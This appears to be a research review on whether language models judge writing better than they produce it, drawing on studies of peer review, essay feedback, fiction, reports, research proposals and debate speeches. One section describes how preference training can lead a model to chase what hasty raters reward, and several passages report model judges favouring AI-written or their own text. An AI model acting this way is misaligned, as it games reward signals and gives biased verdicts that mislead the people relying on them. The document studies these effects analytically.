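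*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) includes a student's paragraph listing television shows, books and songs that the student enjoys with a twin. The teacher praised the details but asked how they develop one central idea, and who the essay's audience is. Gemini 2 Flash generated a comment that many sentences begin with "I love", Llama 3.1 8B a request for more varied sentences, and Mistral 7B a request for more details, which the paragraph already had plenty of. These three comments might improve the paragraph slightly, but none addresses its lack of a central idea.

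The full dataset contains 1,966 paragraphs from three university writing courses, each with one comment by the teacher. Six models also commented on paragraphs from the dataset, under three prompts. Most models made most of the types of comment that the teachers made, but in different proportions. The teachers adjusted their focus to the stage of the draft and the student's performance, and none of the models did this. All six are older or smaller models, so newer ones may do better.

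### Whether models score papers better than they criticise them

Most of these results don't fit the idea that models judge well and write poor critiques. Qwen3-VL's scores were nearly useless, yet its reviews included about a quarter of the essential concerns that human reviewers raised. At AAAI-26, many readers preferred the AI's critiques to human ones. GPT-5 did fairly well at both judging and writing critiques, and Llama 4 Scout did badly at both.

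Part of the explanation may be that a critique can be useful as a list of separate faults, because an author can check each objection and ignore the wrong ones. To give a score, the reviewer has to weigh all the faults against the paper's contribution and reach a single number. Readers of AI reviews complained about this kind of weighing too, citing nitpicking and poor judgement of significance. Models may therefore have less trouble with writing than with deciding what matters, which affects both scores and critiques. They also struggle to predict which research proposals experts will prefer, where the outcome of the work is still unknown.

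None of the studies measured the critique-discrimination gap directly. Scoring was measured by correlation and critiques by the share of faults found, and these measures have no common scale. A direct test could use pairs of papers that differ only in a planted error, and compare how often a model's scores lead an editor to the sound version with how often its critiques do. The two collections of planted errors would suit this test, but so far researchers have used them only to check which errors the written reviews mention.

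### Human reviews as a yardstick

A critique can be right without matching what human reviewers wrote. At *Nature Communications*, a single reviewer raised 14% of the weaknesses the other reviewers named, about half the share at ICLR. Journal reviewers may divide the work by expertise, so low overlap doesn't necessarily mean any of them is wrong. When a model is scored by its agreement with human reviewers, it gets no credit for finding a real fault they missed, just as a judge gets none for a valid reason that is missing from a human list.

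Authors and language models bring other biases when they assess critiques. When researchers submitted their own manuscripts to Multi-Layered Review, they agreed with 92% of the strengths it listed and 68% of the weaknesses they responded to. Some of the rejected criticisms were probably wrong, but authors also have reasons to reject correct ones. GPT-5 rated its own reviews much higher than human ones, which may reflect a preference for its own style. For essay feedback, *FeedEval* (2026) cites evidence that LLM judges agree with human experts only to a limited extent.

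Published reviews may also have been in a model's training data. To avoid this, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez chose models whose training data ended before the ICLR 2026 submission period and switched off web search. But reviews from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025 were online before Claude Sonnet 4 came out, so the model may have been trained on some of them, which could have raised the correlations for Multi-Layered Review. Using revised papers can instead make a model look worse, because it will seem to have missed faults that the authors had already fixed.

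The human reviews may contain model-written text. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers reported using AI for peer review, and an earlier estimate that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at major AI conferences. If reviewers use models to find objections, human and model critiques will overlap more even if models become no better at reviewing. If they use models only to polish their wording, the objections remain their own, but comparisons of style and argument structure become less reliable.

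## Long essays, reports and fiction judged by experts

An essay, report or story has to work as a whole, unlike a list of separate faults. Ordinary models have often judged such texts poorly, and the best evidence that models can write them well comes from models with special training.

### The Writing Quality Benchmark

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five datasets into a test called the Writing Quality Benchmark. Each item is a writing instruction with two responses, and the judge has to choose the one that people preferred. Experts chose the preferred response in four of the datasets, and members of the public chose it in the fifth, LM Arena. Most of the texts are 200 to 400 words long, but those in the Art or Artifice dataset are 1,500 to 3,000 words long.

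The researchers tested general models, a commercial program called Pangram that detects AI-written text, and their own Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM). The table shows how often each chose the preferred text.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3 | Pangram | WQRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | One by a person, one by a model | 1,120 | 8% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
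| Art or Artifice | Stories by people and models | 144 | 56% | 85% | 73% | 81% |
| LAMP-test | Model drafts and expert-edited versions | 1,206 | 38% | 41% | 57% | 73% |
| Style Mimic | Two by people | 300 | 48% | 68% | 47% | 67% |
| LM Arena | Two by models | 1,959 | 55% | 60% | 48% | 51% |
| Average of the five | | | 41% | 64% | 65% | 74% |

Two other reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 52% and 46%. Showing GPT-4o five examples raised its average to 54%, and further examples didn't help.

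GPT-4o's 8% on Synthetic Mirror is much lower than guessing would give, so it could tell the two kinds of text apart but preferred the text written by models. In one example, a model compared a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux with its own version of the same restaurant scene, in which the narrator announces "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model preferred its own version and praised its emotional depth. *Frontier models need only one text* found current models about as accurate as specialised detectors at recognising AI prose, but a model can recognise a style without sharing experts' opinion of it.

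The Synthetic Mirror result also makes WQRM look better than it is, because any program that detects AI text can get a perfect score on that dataset. Without it, WQRM averages 68% and o3 63%, so WQRM's lead shrinks from ten points to about four.

### Using the reward model to select drafts

WQRM is a small model trained on LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers then edited. Each draft and its edited version form a preference pair, since the edited version should be better. LAMP also includes quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. The researchers used 1,000 of these pairs to train WQRM to choose the better paragraph and predict the scores.

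The researchers then tested whether WQRM could improve a model's writing. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing text. Versions of the same two models, trained on the experts' edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft, and WQRM scored every revision. For each draft, three of nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random revision and the highest-scoring revision without knowing which was which.

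The highest-scoring revisions had an average rank of 1.58, the random revisions 2.09 and the first drafts 2.26. Revision without selection improved the average rank by less than 0.2, and selecting the highest-scoring revision improved it by about another 0.5. The writers' preferences matched WQRM's scores 66% of the time. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by less than half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

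General models agreed with experts on the benchmark about as often as they would by chance, while the revising models produced versions that experts preferred. The revising models lacked a judge that could pick those versions out. These results are evidence against the idea that models can recognise good prose but can't produce it. However, the researchers didn't have an ordinary model select revisions for comparison, and the professionals compared the revisions only with other model-written texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the revised texts were nowhere near expert quality.

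### Models that beat trained writers at short fiction

Models did badly in early tests of literary writing. In one from 2024, described in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), stories by models passed three to ten times fewer creativity tests than stories by successful authors. According to *Fabula* (2026), writers complained of clichés, a lack of subtext and predictable, moralising endings.

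The strongest later study is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025). The researchers asked three models and 28 writers from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in the United States to write up to 450 words in the style of a particular award-winning author. The writers and models received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The MFA writers never judged their own work.

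In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages it would have to imitate.

The study reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing an AI passage with the odds of choosing a human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, then:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

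When judging writing quality, the MFA readers chose the prompted models' passages about 27% of the time. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.13, which does not mean an eightfold preference for human writing. The table converts the other odds ratios in the same way.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, better writing | 27% | 57% |
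| Prompted models, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, better writing | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The model clearly lost among experts when it was only prompted, but after fine-tuning it won by a modest margin on quality and a large one on style. Fine-tuning also removed many typical signs of AI prose, such as clichés. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

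Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o agreed with people on only 41% of the pairs in the Writing Quality Benchmark, yet experts preferred passages written by fine-tuned copies of it to passages by trained writers. These results show that a model with a poor judging score can still write well after further training. They don't measure the gap between judging and writing in a single model, because the tasks and the training differ.

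The win covers a narrow task. The model didn't have to invent the events, and the human writers were imitating someone else's voice. Each fine-tuned copy contributed only one passage, which readers compared with three human ones. The study didn't test whether a model can sustain this quality over a chapter or a book.

Experts also agreed with each other more than general readers did. On writing quality, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the MFA readers scored 0.41 for prompted models and 0.67 for fine-tuned ones, while general readers scored 0.08 and 0.12. A single general reader's choice is therefore hard to predict, but the average over hundreds of them still clearly favoured AI. In a *New York Times* quiz that the researchers cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI passages. Whether a model is judged to write better than people can therefore depend on who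 is reading.

### How preference training can favour text that pleases at a glance

Developers usually train chatbots much as OpenAI trained CriticGPT, with a reward model that predicts which responses raters prefer. If the raters are not experts, the reward model learns to predict what non-experts prefer. Raters who read quickly may favour what they notice first, such as clear structure, broad coverage and openly stated emotion.

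Training can also turn a slight preference into a habit. Suppose that 55% of the time, raters prefer a story that ends with a neat moral to one that doesn't. A model trained on their ratings earns slightly more reward by adding a moral to every story. A reader may like the first such ending but will call it a cliché after fifty.

Reward models seem to learn much more about errors than about style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, after removing responses with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length. Standard reward models, which output only a score, agreed with expert annotators on 52.7% of the pairs, although such models reach 95% on a general test that emphasises safety, facts and following instructions. General models used as judges averaged 53.9%. One reward model that reasons before it scores reached 82%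 in English, but two other such models reached only 57% and 63%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain its success.

Training may change how a model writes without a matching change in how it judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models at several stages of training, from base models to ones trained on preferences. The later training made the very short stories they wrote more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when judging. A model's usual style is therefore a poor guide to how it will judge other texts.

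*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how model judges can get scientific writing wrong. Li, Jin and colleagues removed one section, such as the introduction, from computer science papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement of similar length. As judges, the same two models preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped design, the replacement won every time.

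The problem was partly that the rubrics tended to list everything in the paper, so they rewarded sections that crammed it all in and penalised the original authors for details they had deliberately left out. The researchers had another model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics, and kept the revisions that best separated human sections from model-written ones. The new rubrics rewarded sections that were selective and concise. They also favoured the human sections in papers that had not been used in the revisions.

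This method assumes that the human-written sections are better, which the researchers did not check with blind expert comparisons. But the rubrics seem to measure more than whether a human wrote the text, because well-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points and poorly written ones by only 0.37.

Li and colleagues then used such rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B. In blind comparisons on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. For story continuations, the result was 19 to 1. These are small tests by the people who developed the method, and neither includes human writing, but the margins are large. Like the gains in creative writing from rewarding a judge's reasons, these results suggest that training with better judges can improve a model's writing.

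Even the improved rubrics did not capture a change that a program can easily measure. Training lengthened the average sentence in the model's stories from 13 to 27 words, compared with 17 in the human originals, yet the rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 out of 10. When the researchers also rewarded the model for matching human texts on features such as sentence length, the average sentence fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

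### How well models judge essays and reports

Models can judge essays well when the essays differ enough. In *ESSAYBENCH*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) had 14 professional annotators compare Chinese essays by seven models on 80 prompts. An LLM judge scored the same essays on six criteria for each genre, giving more weight to the advanced criteria. DeepSeek-R1's rankings correlated at 0.82 with the human rankings, compared with 0.75 when it used a general scoring prompt.

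The seven models that wrote the texts ranged from GPT-3.5 to much stronger ones such as Grok 3. Telling such different models apart is easier than choosing between two competent drafts, which may explain why this result is so much better than those for creative writing. A high correlation on such a test therefore doesn't show that a judge could help a good writer choose between two versions.

Results for longer texts are mixed. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compares models' verdicts with experts' on research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews, creative writing and long chains of reasoning. The texts average about 9,250 tokens. The best judge, Qwen3-Max with reference material, agreed with the experts 67% of the time. Rubrics raised average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but only from 42%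 to 48% on another that kept the reports' original layout and tables. Judges also had to predict ties, so scores below 50% aren't necessarily worse than guessing.

GPT-5.2 was right 53% of the time on pairs of creative texts, and on 46% of the pairs it chose a different text when the order was swapped. A judge that switches is right in exactly one of the two orders, so it scores 50% on those pairs. If there were few ties, GPT-5.2 must have been right on about 55% of the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash switched even more often, on 62% of pairs, but was right on about 72% of the pairs where it chose the same text twice. Judging each pair in both orders and ignoring contradictory verdicts would therefore help much more with DeepSeek-V4-Flash than with GPT-5.2.

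Accuracy tended to fall with length for surveys and for one set of reports, but not for creative writing, so length alone didn't explain the errors. Some judges mistook broad coverage for an answer. For example, one user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, discussed software at length but gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

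### Planning, repetition, consistency and unsupported claims

A long text adds difficulties that a 400-word passage hardly tests, such as planning, which includes deciding how much to write about each point. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked models for stories of 10,000 words in a single response. Only 74% of first attempts by GPT-5.6 Luna and 21% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of that length. Both models did much better when they first wrote an outline with a target length for each chapter and had to rewrite any chapter that missed it. With a target of 100,000 words, their stories averaged about 95,000 and 108,000 words.

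Repetition can come from poor planning. In the test where models wrote a paper's missing section, GPT-5.6's main fault was writing a short version of the whole paper, which repeated material from the other sections. On the improved rubrics, where the human sections count as 10, it scored 8.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.4. These scores cover selection and focus in general, so they measure repetition only indirectly.

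To measure consistency, researchers count contradictions, such as a character whose name changes. In Wan and Chen's system, the model keeps notes on characters, past events and promises the plot still has to fulfil, and it can search earlier chapters. In stories of about 100,000 words, an LLM judge found about 7 contradictions in the last 10,000 words with either of the two models tested, compared with 9 to 12 when the model had only a running summary. Both the notes and the search helped. In stories of 20,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 8.4 errors per 10,000 words with the full system, 9.4 without the notes and 9.8 without the search.

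Unsupported claims matter most in reports, and scores for writing quality can miss them. Li and colleagues asked models to write a section of a Wikipedia article from memory, given only the article's title and the section's heading. GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8.2, while the human text again scored 10. But a model assigned these scores using a rubric, and it could easily miss a plausible false date. The scores therefore don't measure what share of the claims a source would support.

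A report can also contain true statements about the wrong subject. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a new feature from Anthropic, but the report mainly described an older kind of streaming. The judge, Qwen3-Max, treated the two as the same and scored the report 8.85, against a human score of 5.37. If the judge makes the same mistake as the writer, adding criteria for structure or style won't reveal it.

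### When models score the writing of models

Most scores for long texts come from LLM judges, since few experts have time to read hundreds of novels. These scores depend heavily on the judge. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, used o4-mini to look for contradictions in stories with a target length of 8,000 to 10,000 words. o4-mini found 0.11 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5 and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wan and Chen's judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found many times more errors for newer models. DOME, a writing system tested in both studies, had about 1 error per 10,000 words with o4-mini as the judge and 7 to 10 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, counted in the same way. DOME used different models in the two studies, but the judge probably explains most of the difference.

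Judges also overlook more in longer texts. When the judge read whole stories by an early version of Wan and Chen's system, it reported roughly 40% fewer errors per 10,000 words at 50,000 words than at 20,000, and the rate fell by a similar amount between 50,000 and 100,000. Because this drop did not necessarily mean the writing had improved, Wan and Chen had the judge report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still checking those words against all the earlier text.

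The stories' quality scores are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the stories with notes between 9.0 and 9.3 out of 10 at every length. No experts read these stories, and other studies give little reason to trust such scores. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge and human readers rated human-written stories on 11 dimensions. The rank correlation between their ratings exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration, and it was 0.01 for surprise. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared LLM judges with human panels on marketing ideas and found correlations of typically 0.35 or less. Replacing the judge often changed the ranking of the models.

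Training a judge on human writing doesn't fully remove the circularity. To compare models with people, researchers retrained WQRM on 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all marked 10, and 80 by MFA writers, all marked 7.5. For passages written from detailed instructions, the retrained version's median score was about 7.0 for recent models and 8.6 for MFA writers. This difference is weak evidence that the human passages were better, because the judge had been trained to score human writing highly. The improved rubrics for paper sections have the same weakness, because their developers selected them for scoring human text above model text. In both projects, the blind comparisons, in which readers chose between texts without a model's score, are more convincing.

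## Cases where models judge no better than they write

Many models do little better than chance at choosing between pieces of some kinds of prose, which suggests that judging is not generally easier for them than writing. Several experiments test directly whether it is, and some compare models with people at both tasks. The best-known experiment dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model.

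### The generative AI paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, summaries, reading questions and common sense. Each model answered questions in its own words and also chose answers from lists. Paid online workers judged whether the models' own answers were acceptable. For comparison, workers also chose from the same lists and judged the human-written reference answers.

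On ten of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing acceptable answers but did worse than people at picking the right one. Both models showed this pattern on seven datasets. West and colleagues call it a paradox because people usually have to understand a kind of text before they can write it at an expert level. Their hypothesis is that a person who writes as well as a model will judge clearly better:

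if writing(person) = writing(model), then judging(person) − judging(model) > ε

Here ε is a margin large enough to matter.

The models fell further behind people when the wrong options were harder to spot. GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the wrong ones summarised other documents, but only 19% of the time when the wrong ones contained subtle errors. People did well in both cases. However, GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong summaries, from texts in which the researchers had swapped names and similar details, while people had written the right ones. GPT-4 may have picked some of the wrong summaries because they were in its own style.

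Two features of the design probably made the paradox look stronger than it was. First, some of the human reference answers were very short. When asked why a man went to a bar after a rough day, for example, a model wrote several sentences, while the reference answer was "Settle down". Workers often preferred GPT-4's answers because they were longer and more informative. Second, the human score in the judging task came from a majority vote of three workers, which is usually more accurate than one person's choice.

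West and colleagues suggest several explanations but did not test them. Training rewards a model for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only where it helps the model reproduce it. A model learns from a huge number of authors, so it may get the style of a document right and the details wrong. It may have seen so many solved problems that it can reuse a solution where a person would have to reason. Finally, developers may have favoured methods that improve writing, because writing is harder for people and therefore more valuable.

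### Comparing a model with people and with itself

The paradox is about how models compare with people, so a model can show it and still judge better than it writes. Suppose a person writes acceptable answers 60% of the time and picks the right option 95% of the time, while a model scores 80% and 85%. The model writes better than the person and judges worse, but it still scores higher at judging than at writing.

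West and colleagues' image experiments gave results like this. Midjourney drew images from descriptions, and other models (versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP) chose which of two images matched a description. The last column gives the best model's score, corrected for guessing.

| Descriptions from | Midjourney drew a matching image | People chose correctly | Best model chose correctly | Best model, corrected |
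|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 93% | 88% | 75 |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 99% | 85% | 71 |
| T2ICompBench | 71% | 97% | 88% | 76 |
| DrawBench | 63% | 100% | 85% | 69 |

The models chose less accurately than people on all four sets, as the hypothesis predicts. But they chose correctly more often than Midjourney drew correctly, and this was still true on two sets after the correction. The image results are weak evidence about the gap within one model, because no model did both tasks and the researchers assumed that people would draw worse without measuring it.

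A follow-up, *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024), describes a case in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then misjudged the same answer. When judging, a model can fail to use the knowledge it used to answer, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, measured the gap within single models. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then chose the one it judged best. The researchers subtracted the average score of a randomly picked answer from the average score of the chosen one. A positive difference means the model's judgement improved its output, as in the generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues defined.

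The tests covered school mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions and following instructions. In 54 of 56 comparisons, the models did not do significantly better by choosing an answer than by picking one at random. On trivia, choosing raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy only from 79.9% to 80.1%, and the small model LLaMA-2 7B did much worse by choosing (20%) than by picking at random (37%). The strongest models tended to gain a little on nearly every task. Giving some of the weaker models more examples or asking them to reason first made little difference.

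These results show that models in 2024 gained little from choosing among their own answers, but they don't show that the models judged less accurately than they wrote. GPT-4 Turbo already solved 93.6% of the mathematics problems, so even a perfect judge could have added only 6.4 percentage points. The researchers also sampled answers to which the model assigned high probability, so many questions may have had no right answer among the samples.

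Jiang and colleagues tested how much the wrong answers matter by replacing them with right answers to other trivia questions. The models then chose answers much more accurately than they wrote them. Their ability to judge hadn't changed, so the result of comparing judging with writing depends heavily on which wrong answers the judge sees.

Training may matter too. Two models that had learned to fill in missing parts of a text, instead of only predicting the next token, gained 4 to 6 points from choosing on both trivia and misconceptions. Their training data also differed from the other models', so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

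### Judging proposals for AI safety research

Research proposals are harder to judge than trivia answers because nobody has done the research yet. Baig and colleagues built a test called TASTE from 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses pairs of proposals that one researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart.

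The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. The 95% interval for this result is:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 0.60 ± 0.10

Fable 5's true accuracy could therefore be from about 50%, which is chance, to about 70%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals and the best of 19 scores is probably partly luck. The human estimate of 77% is based on 85 pairs, so its interval is about 68% to 86%. People probably do better than Fable 5 on this test, but the difference could be much smaller than 17 points.

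Models released after Fable 5 did no better. The lowest of the 19 scores was about 41%, but if 19 models guessed on 92 pairs, the lowest score would probably be about that low too. So a score somewhat below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model systematically prefers worse proposals.

On some pairs, though, models seem to prefer the proposal that experts like less. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Both researchers and models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so some of their errors came from applying a different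 standard rather than from misjudging the research.

One objection to TASTE is that neither the people nor the models made a serious effort. Researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four minutes to discuss it. Before the discussions, they agreed on only 53% of pairs that answered the same question, which is close to chance. The 77% comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, on pairs chosen for a clear difference, while the models worked alone. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it might improve further if it could also discuss the proposals. The other models tested at several levels of effort did not improve consistently. TASTE is thus good evidence that models are poor at quick judgements of proposals, but weaker evidence about what they could do with more time.

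A model can also judge one kind of text well and another poorly. Claude Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines a test of rating philosophical critiques with two other tests, but it scored near chance on TASTE.

### How a stricter prompt changes a judge's verdicts

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked more narrowly whether a proposal's planned experiments could properly test its hypothesis. They took 1,099 machine-learning papers submitted to ICLR and had a model extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, without the results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the soundness scores the conference's reviewers gave the full paper, and left out papers with middling scores.

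Twelve models judged every proposal under two prompts, a standard prompt to assess it and an aggressive prompt to call it unsound unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong. The table shows how often models approved each kind of proposal.

| Model | Unsound, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Unsound, aggressive prompt | Sound, aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
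| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 95% | 6% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 97% | 28% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 98% | 24% | 60% |
| Average of 12 models | 74% | 92% | 20% | 36% |

The aggressive prompt made the models stricter but, on average, no more accurate. With the standard prompt, they judged 26% of the unsound proposals and 92% of the sound ones correctly, an average of 59%. With the aggressive prompt, the figures were 80% and 36%, an average of 58%. Guessing would give 50%. But Claude Opus 4.6's average rose from 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 70% to 50% because it rejected every proposal.

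A yes-or-no verdict depends on how well the model can tell good proposals from bad ones and on how good a proposal must be before the model approves it. A model that can rank most sound proposals above most unsound ones will still approve nearly all proposals, sound or not, if its threshold is too low. Choosing the better of two proposals avoids this problem because it doesn't require a threshold. The low scores on SoundnessBench therefore partly reflect a badly set threshold, but the weak results on TASTE, where models compared proposals, show that the threshold isn't the only problem.

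The labels are imperfect because the conference's reviewers had seen the experimental results. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound when given the standard prompt.

These researchers' verdicts also give a rough human score, which, as on TASTE, is higher than most models' scores. The published percentages imply that their verdicts matched the reviewers' labels on about 260 of the 327 proposals. The researchers rejected 92% of the proposals that reviewers had found unsound and approved 58% of the sound ones, an average of 75%. On the same proposals, the models averaged 59% with the standard prompt, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 69%. The researchers' lead over Sonnet could be due to chance, but their lead over the typical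 model is too large for that.

### Writing research proposals

*IDEATASTE* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also tested models as writers in the same field. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, including code generation and machine learning systems. The models could search only papers published by the end of 2025. The study then checked how closely their proposals resembled what people published in those areas from January to August 2026.

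To compare ideas, a language model summarised every proposal and paper in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, a judge model looked at the five most similar proposals and decided which parts of the paper at least one of them matched. Rare matches counted more. If p is the share of human papers whose part matches that of a similar human paper, the weight of that part is:

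weight = −log₂(p)

A part has a weight of 1 if half of the papers share it with another paper, and a weight of 4 if only one in sixteen does.

The human level is the score the 2026 papers get when matched against one another. The models' proposals reached 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. The proposals matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches and plans. Giving models an overview of the field or having them write up to 17 times as many proposals still left them far below the human level.

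A proposal with a low match may still contain a good idea that nobody has pursued. The people who published in 2026 could also read one another's new work, which the models could not. The scores don't rise with newer models. In machine learning systems, where the human level was 13.6%, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 reached 6.0% when its copies could see one another's proposals, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 reached 2.3% under the same conditions.

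The expert review is better evidence of quality. Experts who didn't know which texts came from models rated the models' proposals below the 2026 papers. The difference was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. The proposals that matched no human paper got the lowest ratings, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas rather than good ones that researchers had overlooked. The comparison probably favours the human papers, because people tend to publish projects that have worked. The six models included inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite, so stronger models might write better proposals.

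Models do worse than people at both judging and writing research proposals, and nothing in these studies suggests that they are better at judging. The studies use different models, measures and areas of research, so they can't show which gap is larger. But the two weaknesses look related, since being able to predict whether a plan will work helps with both tasks. Models approve experiments that can't test their hypothesis, and they write plans that experts expect to fail.

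Experts find this prediction hard too. In earlier studies that Zhong and colleagues cite, experts rated models' research ideas above human ones, but the gap narrowed once researchers carried the ideas out.

### Debate speeches

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested models both as judges and as writers of persuasive speeches. As judges, 23 models scored 631 opening speeches on a scale from 1 to 5. The speeches covered 76 topics and averaged about 600 words. Expert human debaters had given 152 of them, and older computer systems had produced the rest, some by joining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech.

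Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and Qwen-72B did slightly better than that. Larger models usually did better, but the reasoning model o3 did worse than several simpler ones. The strong judges ranked the sources of speeches in much the same order as people did, but gave machine-written speeches lower scores than people did. Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, an average score of about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings.

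The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches on the same topics. All five judge models rated these speeches above those of the expert debaters. No people rated them, so the study doesn't show that human listeners would prefer GPT-4.1's speeches. Models' preference for their own writing can't fully explain the result, because judges from other companies, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also rated GPT-4.1's speeches higher. But models from different companies may share a preference for polished AI prose.

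The judges could have agreed well with people on the older speeches just by rewarding fluency, because the human speeches in that set were among the best and many of the machine-made ones were clumsy. Comparing two fluent speeches requires closer attention to the arguments. The human speeches were also transcripts of recordings, and spoken language often reads less smoothly than text written for the page. The study is therefore decent evidence that models can judge speeches about as well as an individual person, but weak evidence that they write better speeches than experts do.

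### When judging leads and when it doesn't

Models most clearly judge better than they write when the criteria are explicit and a text either meets them or doesn't. West and colleagues found this even in the experiments that gave the paradox its name. They asked GPT-4 for texts that met exact conditions, such as a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". GPT-4 struggled to write such texts, but it was often better at judging whether its texts met the conditions. Like the conditions of a 3-SAT puzzle, these are easier to check than to satisfy.

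Obvious flaws also make judging easy. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced parts of them so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But the model approved about a third of the proposals with naturally occurring flaws.

Models tend to lose their advantage at judging when the options differ mainly in ways they can't detect. This can happen when a model chooses among its own answers, and it may also have happened in TASTE. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade a larger set of proposals and kept the ones it rated highest, which removed many of the differences a model could easily detect. People then picked out the differences that remained. The models would probably have scored higher on unfiltered proposals.

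Models can even do better at writing than at judging when many answers are acceptable. If a model is asked why a man in a story went to a bar, any plausible reason will do, but a multiple-choice question about the same story has one right option and may include others that are nearly right.

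## What a high judging score says about a model's capability

Judging tests are cheap to run, so evaluators would like to use them instead of writing tests. Specialists in testing people call a test valid for a purpose if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. For example, a test of how well people mark essays may be valid for choosing an examiner but not an essayist.

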